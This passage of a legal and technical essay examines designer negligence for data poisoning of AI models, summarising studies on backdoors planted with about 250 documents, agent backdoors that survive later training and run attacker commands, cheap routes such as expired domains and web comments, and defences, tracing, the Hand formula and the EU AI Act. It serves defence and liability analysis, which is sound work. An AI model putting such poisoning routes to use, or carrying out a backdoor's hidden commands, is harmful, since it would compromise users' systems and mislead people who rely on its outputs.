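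The middle description seems best for deciding whether the dose adviser's maker was careless, because negligence is about precautions. A limit on extreme reports would have stopped these five and many others like them. The company should weigh the burden of adding the limit against the chance of any attack it would stop, which is nearer 5% than one in a million. 50% is too high because it includes subtler attacks that the limit would miss. This approach also protects a designer whose attacker used a method that no reasonable precaution would have stopped, unless releasing the system at all was careless.

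### Hindsight

Even the middle description may look more obvious after the attack than before. In Compliance reports that courts generally accept that "nothing is unforeseeable", especially in retrospect, so they ask what was reasonable to expect. One court said this standard excluded "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination".

Designers have good reason to worry about how juries apply that limit. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others received the same evidence about the risk but were also told that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had followed. A majority of them judged the city negligent. Jurors who have just heard how five reports put a patient in hospital will probably make the same mistake.

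Describing the attack more narrowly is a poor remedy, because it would also protect a company that had received a clear warning. If an employee had warned the dose adviser's maker that a few extreme reports could raise everyone's dose, the maker would still not have known which group would send them or when. Juries must already judge a company by what it knew or should have known beforehand, so courts can deal with hindsight more directly by pointing them to evidence from that time, such as published research and earlier incidents. In Compliance similarly argues that each reported misuse of a product already on the market makes the next one harder to call unforeseeable.

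Rane describes a more sceptical view, held by the legal realists, that judges first decide who deserves the blame and then use foreseeability to justify that decision. If the realists are right, a judge who thinks the company should pay will describe the attack broadly, so that it seems foreseeable, and one who sympathises with the company will describe the same attack in enough detail that it does not. Designers then could not know in advance which attacks they must guard against, unless courts or legislators had already settled how broadly to describe an attack.

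## How easy poisoning is and how often it has happened

To avoid hindsight, a court has to ask what a designer could have read before the attack. Until recently, much of what had been published suggested that scale protected models trained on huge amounts of data, because researchers usually described a poisoner's power as a percentage of the training data. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, distorted warfarin doses with poisoning rates of 8% and 20%. Eight percent of a small medical dataset is about a hundred records, but for a large language model it would be many millions of web pages.

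### Getting into the data

Most early studies also assumed that the poisoner could already change the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether a stranger with little money could get anything into it. They looked at ten image datasets whose makers publish them as lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed domain name stops paying for it, somebody else can buy it and choose what its addresses send to people who download the dataset later.

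In August 2022 the researchers checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, which is roughly 40,000 pictures in the first and 70,000 in the second. Some known attacks needed no more than that share, but they assumed that the poisoner could also change the captions, which a domain's new owner cannot do.

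Carlini and colleagues found a second weakness, in datasets built from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but it stays in any copy made before they do. Wikipedia was copied on a predictable enough schedule that a poisoner could time an edit to land just before the copy was made.

The researchers did not poison anything. They looked for signs that anyone was already using the expired domains this way and found none. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. From February 2023, a company that trained on one of these lists could have known that strangers could cheaply control part of it, but it could still have doubted that such a small part would affect a large language model.

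### The 250-document experiment

That doubt became much harder to defend in October 2025, when Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a poisoner needs a percentage of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and trained three models for each combination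 of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. They chose gibberish because they could measure it as soon as the first stage of training ended, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows up only after the model has learned to follow instructions.

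To measure success, they gave each model the openings of 300 real documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability of each token $w_t$ given the ones before it. If every token were one of ten equally likely options, the perplexity would be 10. The researchers judged that a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested.

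The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in all. The table shows what share of the training data they made up for each model size at the standard ratio. Its last column shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the data, the share used in an earlier study of the same backdoor.

| Parameters | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
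|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model. If a poisoner had needed 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would have required about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. The likely reason is that honest data almost never contains the trigger, as with the unusual box on the dose adviser's form. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for any dilution. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because a bigger set draws on more places where an outsider can plant text, while the number of poisoned documents needed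 stays the same.

They got similar results in smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

They also tested fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed, and the model still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. Fine-tuning data is usually harder for an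 outsider to reach, though, because companies collect much of it privately.

Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers, announced the findings on 9 October 2025. The work came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, so at least one major designer, Anthropic, knew of the result before the public did. Anthropic warned that anyone's blog post or personal website could become part of a model's training data. The UK AI Security Institute said that almost anyone could create poisoned content.

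### How much follows from gibberish

Making a chatbot write nonsense after a rare phrase causes little harm and gains the poisoner little. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by modern standards. Anthropic wrote that it "remains unclear how far this trend will hold" in larger models, according to the press report *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*.

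The main experiment also did not put the poisoned models through the later stages of training that a commercial chatbot receives. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. According to the same press report, 50 to 100 examples showing a model how to ignore the trigger made a backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost removed it. But a designer can only write such examples after discovering the trigger. Ordinary safety training uses millions of examples, but probably very few contain an attacker's secret trigger.

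In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested both of these gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. They poisoned only the web text used in the first stage of training, then trained the model on clean examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on practice tasks with checkable solutions. The backdoor survived all three of these later stages.

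The attack's success rate depended on the model's size and on the trigger. With a trigger that could appear in a user's ordinary work, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test requests for a model with 600 million parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. With a rare trigger that the attacker had to place in something the agent read, it succeeded on only 10.5% even for the largest model. A request counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This gives a higher success rate than a single attempt would, though a popular agent would receive similar requests many times.

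An ordinary test of ability would not have exposed the backdoor. After the first stage, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

These results don't show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. The main attack used 0.1% of the training data, around 500,000 documents by the researchers' figures. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests. All three sizes of model were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment shows that bigger models were easier to poison but gives little evidence about whether adding more clean data would dilute the poison.

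### From a comment box to a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. An outsider first has to get text through the crawler and the filters. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* how often a comment posted on somebody else's web page would end up in the training data. They simulated the comments on saved pages to avoid harming real sites.

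They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced real comments with their own, 71.9% of these were still there after the usual software had extracted the text. The filters for one well-documented training set then let 5.5% through:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So about 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed, and getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts. That is too many comments to type by hand, but software could post them automatically.

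This does not give a price for the 250-document backdoor, because the test comments averaged under 40 words and the poisoned documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but none got into the extracted text. Companies' private filters may be better or worse than the public ones tested. Some designers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change what a model states as fact.

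The researchers then trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the rate at which it favoured the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean instruction training lowered the rate to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model after the same training. This training removed over 85% of the effect in the largest models and about 60% in the smallest.

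Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the backdoor becoming stronger as models grew. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. But clean training may easily reverse a preference between aircraft makers, because that preference affects answers to ordinary questions, whereas clean training rarely includes the situation that triggers a backdoor. The first experiment gave designers some reason to expect later training to remove poison, but the second was a clear warning against relying on it.

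Percentages still matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models and compared their perplexity on clean text, in this case the text's unpredictability to the model reading it. For a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the relative increase roughly followed

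$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ changed with the size of the model and the length of training. In the dose adviser, the dose shifts in proportion to the poisoned share, so the extra squared error grows with the square of that share and $a$ is exactly 2. The researchers prove that many smooth models behave this way near their best settings. Their language models did not, since $a$ was not a whole number, and they suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible. In any case, a fixed number of documents would do less and less general damage as the share shrank. Someone like Poison Fountain's organisers, who want to degrade models as a whole, therefore gets less encouragement from the 250-document result than someone planting a backdoor.

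### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Very few public cases since Tay clearly involve a stranger changing a trained model. One possible example is a 2020 case in MITRE's catalogue of attacks. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual surge in reports of one family of ransomware and traced it to VirusTotal, a site where anyone can upload suspicious files for security companies to analyse. Someone had uploaded many altered copies of a single sample, and several companies' systems had begun to label them as that ransomware, although many of the copies would not run. MITRE treats the case as poisoning, but the public account doesn't show how any particular model changed.

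The false story of Donald Trump's death from rabies is much better documented, and it almost certainly involved retrieval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo's answer drew on a fake article from a site called WKNA49 and also cited an unrelated ABC News report. The fact-checking site Mimikama found that WKNA49 had taken the story from Reddit and presented it as real news. The Reddit posts gave 7 June 2026 as the date of death, and the database dates the incident to 25 June. Eighteen days would be very little time for a company to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it, but a search tool can find a new page within hours.

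Gray wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had absorbed the story, which makes it sound as if the model itself had changed. But DuckDuckGo could have foreseen this attack without knowing anything about training data, because the *PoisonedRAG* experiment had shown in 2024 that a few planted texts could control an answer. Reddit also knew about the group, and told Gray that it had taken no action because the posts were clearly satire. A human reader might well agree, but the search tool presented the story as news.

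State-linked publishers have tried something similar on a far larger scale. A network of pro-Russian sites known as Pravda published around 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that AI systems might be the intended audience, partly because the sites were awkward for people to use. The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests.

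That figure probably overstates the danger to ordinary users. In August 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that four chatbots had repeated such claims in only 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. They thought the chatbots used these sites mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. Seven of the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had cited Pravda articles, which is evidence that they retrieved the articles when answering. Neither study shows that the network changed a trained model, though some of its articles may well be in training data.

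A later test also points towards search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well, but that AI summaries in search engines failed to challenge false narratives more often than the search engines themselves did. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, while those in Microsoft's Bing usually didn't. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, a change that didn't require retraining a model.

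### Cheap poisoning of open-weight models

In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. This took her about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run remote code.

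She was demonstrating a danger and did not attack anyone. She also trained the copy herself, so her position was closer to that of the dishonest supplier in *BadNets* than to that of someone who slips a document into a company's data. The hundred dollars bought no influence over the original model or anyone else's copy. To harm people, an attacker would have to persuade them to download the poisoned version, perhaps from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face.

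*AISLE's The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar demonstration in which one person trained each model on a single graphics processor in between 14 minutes and a few hours. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models inserted potentially malicious code every time. They worked normally otherwise.

Companies that build on downloaded models can no longer treat poisoning as an obscure risk. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could each let attackers run code through coding agents.

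### What a designer could have known, and when

For each danger, the table shows when a designer who followed published research and the news could first have known of it, and what the designer could still reasonably have doubted.

| From | What a designer could have known | What it could still have doubted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Strangers will abuse a chatbot that learns from them, as they did with Tay | Whether they could corrupt a less open system |
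| 2018 | False records can make a dosing model's advice dangerous, as Jagielski and colleagues showed | Whether an outsider could supply such a large share of the data |
| February 2023 | Outsiders can cheaply control part of some published datasets, as Carlini and colleagues showed | Whether such a small part would affect a large language model |
| 2024 | A few planted texts can control what a retrieval system answers, as *PoisonedRAG* showed | How often outsiders would try it on a public search tool |
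| October 2025 | About 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, as Souly and colleagues showed | Whether more harmful behaviour would need more, and whether it would survive later training |
| July 2026 | Comments on other people's pages can get through a crawl and standard filters, as Graf and colleagues estimated | Whether its own filters would do better |
| October 2026 | A backdoor in web text can survive clean later training and hijack an agent, as Hu and colleagues showed | Whether a few hundred documents could do it in a much larger model |

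The dates matter more for some designers than for others. The maker of the symptom checker did not need the 250-document experiment to know it should check its ratings, because Tay had shown that strangers will abuse an open channel, and Hillel and colleagues showed in 2025 that one user's votes could change a language model. A company that finished training a model in the summer of 2025 has a better excuse for not looking for a few hundred bad documents among billions. The excuse is weaker if the company was still selling that model a year later, since it could have tested the model again once the result was public.

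Some designers would also find it hard to claim that they didn't know about the research. Carlini and colleagues included staff from Google, Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Hu and colleagues included staff from Anthropic. A small clinic that adapts a downloaded model has no such research team, but it could have read about Paxton-Fear's experiment in the technology press.

### What incident reports leave out

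All of this is evidence that poisoning can work, but the negligence formula also requires the probability that somebody will do it, and the public record is little help in estimating that. The Virginia railway could point to 40 years without anyone tampering with its switches. Tampering that derailed a train would have been noticed, but a backdoor can go unnoticed in a model for years if nobody supplies the trigger. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that the industry has no reliable tools for detecting backdoors.

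Suppose that outsiders had poisoned 20 commercial models, and that each case had a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so a clean public record would be the likeliest outcome even then. It would be just as consistent with nobody having tried.

Existing records can also mislead. The AI Incident Database entry on the rabies story relies on three press articles and identifies the developers of the underlying system only as "AI search technology developers". The OECD's machine-written entry attributes the same event to poisoned training data, but the answer cited a web page, so counting the event as an attack on a trained model would probably be wrong.

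A useful report would have to come from the company, because outsiders can rarely see which data a system learned from or retrieved. It would identify the corrupted source, whether the model itself had changed, and the dates when the company was first warned and when it acted. Reports of failed attacks would be valuable too. If the symptom checker's maker reported that it had blocked 30 attempts in a year to falsify its ratings, its competitors could no longer call such an attack a remote possibility, and a jury would have evidence to use in the formula instead of a guess.

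## What precautions achieve and whether poisoners can be traced

Besides the chance of an attack, a jury applying the negligence formula needs to know what the available precautions achieve and what they cost.

### Recording sources and filtering data

A designer can start by recording where each example came from and when it arrived. These records are most useful after an attack, when the company wants to delete everything that came from one account or website. The makers of a picture dataset can also publish a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if the file changes. Fingerprints would stop anyone who bought the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues found, because the new owner's pictures would not match. But they would also exclude a picture that its honest owner had resized, and they would not protect against a page that contained poison from the start.

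Filters search the data for poisoned examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) explains why this can work. Ordinary examples teach a model many unrelated things, but poisoned examples succeed only if together they push the model towards the poisoner's goal, which can leave a statistical pattern that a filter can detect.

Many filters look for the pattern by comparing examples with one another. *GradSentry* (2026) points out that this makes them depend on the amount of data, which is a particular problem when poisoned examples are a tiny minority. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would flag about 1.5 million of them while catching at most 250 poisoned ones. Removing all the flagged documents would probably do the model little harm, but nobody could read them all to find the poisoned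 ones.

Filters that catch old attacks may also miss new ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that caught every poisoned example in an older backdoor attack. Against a subtler attack, which changed a model's opinion of a person, country or religion, the same kinds of filter caught less than 6%, even when they were given a description of how the attack worked. One filter without this information flagged 7.8% of a clean comparison set but at most 1.2% of the poisoned data, so it did worse than chance. However, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, and in the main tests every example was poisoned. An outsider who could plant only a few documents would struggle to repeat it.

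### The median and its limits

The dose adviser's designer could reduce the influence of extreme reports by recommending the median (the middle value when the reports are sorted) instead of the average. Suppose the 100 honest reports consist of 20 each of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mg. The table shows what happens as an outsider adds false reports of 100 mg.

| False reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
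| 0 | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| 5 | 14.3 mg | 10 mg |
| 25 | 28 mg | 11 mg |
| 75 | 48.6 mg | 12 mg |
| 101 | 55.2 mg | 100 mg |

Five false reports don't move the median. It stays within the range of the honest reports as long as they are the majority, but once false reports are the majority, it jumps to 100 mg and is less accurate than the average.

The median is easier to corrupt in a small group. If the adviser calculates a separate median for the ten patients over 80, eleven false reports are enough to raise their dose to 100 mg. The company could accept only one report per account, but people can open many accounts. Asking for a prescription number would be a stronger check, though it would cost more to run and would turn some honest patients away. If honest reports follow a bell curve, the median also needs about 57% more of them to be as precise as an average.

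Models with many inputs need more elaborate methods. Jagielski and colleagues proposed one called TRIM, which repeatedly retrains the model on only the examples it currently fits best. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested TRIM and two other defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. All three assume that false examples look unusual. When the false values were close to genuine ones, most of the defences made the model less accurate than it was with no defence. In one illustration, TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the false ones.

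Some of the defences helped against cruder attacks, but only while the poison made up less than about 15% of the data. Most existing methods also require the designer to know the poisoned share in advance, which is unrealistic. They still make poisoning harder, because the poisoner has to use ordinary-looking false examples, which each do less damage, and so needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need the poisoned share. It evaluates each data point using the model's uncertainty about that kind of case, and improved on the older methods when the poison was both plentiful and hard to spot.

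### Proven limits on the damage

A few methods come with a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the poisoner tries, provided that the number of poisoned examples stays below a limit. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, build on one that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example sits in only one part, so at worst it changes one vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With $V_1$ votes for the leading answer and $V_2$ for the runner-up, the result survives any $k$ changed examples if

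$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

This condition is too strict for language, because there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose ten models vote on a dose, and five answer "10 mg" and five answer "ten milligrams". A single changed vote can decide which wording wins, but that is harmless. For "100 mg" to win, a poisoner would have to change four votes, two from each group. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate how many examples a poisoner must change to produce a particular harmful answer, as well as how many would change the answer at all.

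In one test, voting among many models could guarantee the actions of an AI agent that uses other software, even if a poisoner had changed up to 0.5% of its training examples. Voting also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But running many models for every answer is slow and expensive. Retraining only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The models in these tests were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison already in that model.

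Extending the method to pretraining looks impractical. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents needs a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. If the models split the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the 250-document experiment, each would train on only about half a billion.

Other guarantees apply to a single model and don't need a vote. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact worst case that a poisoner could cause, but so far only for small linear models. Methods for larger models overestimate what the poisoner could do at each step of training, so their guarantees may be true but too loose to be useful, such as a guarantee that the dose adviser will recommend between 0 and 100 mg.

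### Testing and repairing a finished model

If poison gets through, the designer may still find it by testing the model. To see how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors for *ToxScreen*. They assumed that the tester could examine the model's parameters and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

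The most successful method added each of about 24,000 random words and word fragments to test requests and ranked them by how often they produced the misbehaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list, which a real tester could not do without already knowing it. Three methods that had to construct the trigger from scratch never succeeded. A longer trigger would also require a far bigger list, since 24,000 fragments form 576 million ordered pairs.

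Some models misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one, 97% of random candidate triggers had the same effect as the real trigger, so finding the real one was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model is suspicious anyway, and a designer could reasonably decide not to release it. Questioning a model can also help, but it raises false alarms. Draganov and colleagues had another model judge the answers. It flagged something odd every time it assessed a model poisoned with the plain version of their attack, but also 30% of the time when it assessed an unpoisoned one. The method did much worse when the planted opinion appeared only after a trigger.

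A designer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by pruning, or deleting parts of the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports earlier findings that pruning followed by further training could greatly weaken backdoors while largely preserving accuracy. Pruning alone did far more harm to the performance of the language models that Hughes and colleagues tested. Removing half of one type of component cut the success rate of a backdoor meant to suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made models hostile in tone was harder to remove. It worked more often with 90% of the network gone than before pruning, although by then the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test.

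Further training on clean data works best against a backdoor when the designer knows what the backdoor does. Souly, Davies, Gal and others found that 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. The backdoor that switched a pretrained model into German faded only slowly with training on ordinary clean text, but it almost disappeared after training on 2,000 German questions with English answers. To write those examples, the researchers had to know what the backdoor did, but not what triggered it. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived three stages of clean training, so designers can't assume that ordinary training will remove a backdoor they don't know about.

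### Pausing and rolling back

The maker of a system that learns in use can also stop the learning or return to an earlier version. Suppose the symptom checker's maker saves a copy every week and discovers in week 10 that false ratings began in week 3. Going back to the copy from the end of week 2 removes both the poison and eight weeks of honest corrections. If the maker doesn't know when the attack began, it may go back too far or not far enough.

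An automatic alarm could pause learning whenever the dose adviser's recommendation changes by more than 10% in a week. That would catch a sudden attack, but a rise of 1% a week would never set it off and would increase the dose by 68% in a year. Comparing each new version's recommendation with a dose that doctors have approved would catch the slow rise as well. However, outsiders could stop the system from learning by deliberately triggering either alarm.

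### The Hand formula

The formula that weighs a precaution's cost against the expected harm it would prevent comes from Judge Learned Hand, and lawyers call it the Hand formula. Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of a poisoning attack that would cause a loss of $20 million, and a filter would cut that chance to 1%. The expected saving in dollars is

$$(0.02 - 0.01) \times 20{,}000{,}000 = 200{,}000$$

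If the filter costs $150,000 a year, the company should install it. If it costs $300,000 a year, the company can reasonably go without it, even if an attack later happens.

The cost should include any harm the filter does. Suppose the filter costs $100,000 to run but also removes honest reports from patients with unusual needs, who then get worse advice that causes an expected $120,000 of harm a year. The total of $220,000 is more than the filter saves, so leaving the filter out would not be careless.

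### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from past records, because a levee doesn't change the weather. A filter may change what poisoners do. To see the effect, split the 2% into a 10% chance that somebody attacks during the year and a 20% chance that the attack succeeds. In tests, the filter halves the chance of success, which produces the saving of $200,000. If attackers then adapt and the filter stops only 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the saving becomes

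$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.06 \times 20{,}000{,}000 = 24{,}000$$

At that figure, the company no longer has to install the $150,000 filter. Limiting the number of reports per account would cost $5,000 and might still be worthwhile if it saves as much.

The 10% is just as uncertain, since many attacks never become public. A filter might lower it by deterring attackers, which would make the filter worth more than the tests suggested. But some of those attackers might attack a competitor instead, and then the company would save money without making patients as a whole much safer.

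Adding more precautions doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because similar filters tend to miss the same things, and a poisoner who gets past one may get past them all. Three filters that each stop half of all attacks would let through only one in eight if they worked independently.

Experts will therefore give juries very different figures, each based on a defensible guess about how attackers will behave. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to compare attacks and defences on common benchmarks, partly to help courts develop a standard of care. Such comparisons are useful evidence of what a company could have known, but they test a filter only against the attacks in the benchmark, and a poisoner can use a different attack.

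### Tracing bad behaviour to the data

When precautions fail, the company may want to know which training examples caused the damage. Many older tracing methods rely on gradients, which show how each example would change the model's parameters. Companies rarely keep gradients for large models because they take up too much storage.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace insecure code suggested by a programming assistant to poisoned files in its fine-tuning data. After a user reports a bad suggestion, a separate language model describes what is unsafe about it. The system then searches the fine-tuning data for similar code, and the language model checks each match for the same flaw. Most of the tests mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones. The paper reports high accuracy and few false identifications, even against two attacks designed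 to avoid tracing.

The shortlist matters because even a small error rate could implicate many innocent people. A method that checked all 80,000 clean files and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag 80 of them. Even if it also found every poisoned file, four out of five flagged files would be clean.

The approach works only if the company has kept its training data and somebody notices the bad code. It also requires users to report problems honestly, because a hostile user could send a false report to get a competitor's good code removed.

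Retrieved documents should be easier to trace, because the system consults only a few for each answer and can record which ones. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that starts from a wrong answer, checks the most relevant documents and removes those it classifies as responsible. It repeats the search until it finds no more poisoned documents among the top results. Checking the entire database would take too much computing power and risk wrongly flagging harmless documents.

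### Finding the person responsible

Even perfect tracing of this kind identifies only a file. The file may come from an anonymous account or a comment on somebody else's website, or its publisher may have copied it in good faith. A prosecutor would still have to prove who wrote it and what they intended.

Companies can make this easier by preparing before an attack. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues urged designers to build systems "with forensics in mind", including alerts for attacks, suitable logs, and plans for responding and recovering. For the symptom checker, a useful log would link each rating to an account, a time and the version of the model that learned from it. Investigators could then see whether hundreds of accounts had appeared on the same day and rated the same dangerous advice as helpful.

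Such a log would also show which patients had asked about which symptoms. The company could delete names after a few months, but a slow attack might last longer. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to consider civil liberties, and gave the example of dissidents who trick facial recognition to avoid an oppressive government. Records that identify poisoners could also expose people like these.

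When poisoners are hard to trace, the law has little effect on them. Suppose the patient's damages are $1 million, and she has a 2% chance of identifying whoever sent the false ratings. Her claim against that person is worth at most $20,000 on average, before legal costs, and less if the poisoner can't pay. Prosecutors and regulators also struggle to identify poisoners, so the pressure to compensate victims and prevent attacks falls on designers, whose names are known, even if everyone agrees that the poisoner is more to blame.

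Designers also control most of the records that could identify a poisoner. Where juries divide damages by fault, a company may reduce its share by using good logs to show that somebody else corrupted the ratings, though the same logs may show that staff ignored an alarm. If a company should have kept logs but didn't, a court could follow *Haft*, the motel drowning case, and require it to prove that the poisoned ratings did not cause the patient's injury.

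## What legislation and official guidance now expect of designers

In the European Union, a statute that explicitly mentions data poisoning will soon require makers of some AI systems to guard against it. A second European law, which takes effect in December 2026, largely settles who pays when poisoned software injures somebody. American judges still have to rely mostly on older cases to decide whether makers have such a duty and who pays for injuries.

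### Data poisoning in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and systems that assess people's credit, but not ordinary entertainment chatbots like Tay.

The most important wording on poisoning is in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data ("data poisoning"). Since makers must detect and resolve attacks as well as prevent them, legislators evidently expected some to succeed. A successful attack therefore doesn't by itself prove a breach. The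 measures must also suit the circumstances and the risks, so makers can weigh costs much as the Hand formula does.

Someone who sends false reports through the dose adviser's own form can still count as "unauthorised" because, as in hacking law, permission to report a dose is not permission to corrupt the model. In any case, the sentence about data poisoning doesn't repeat the word.

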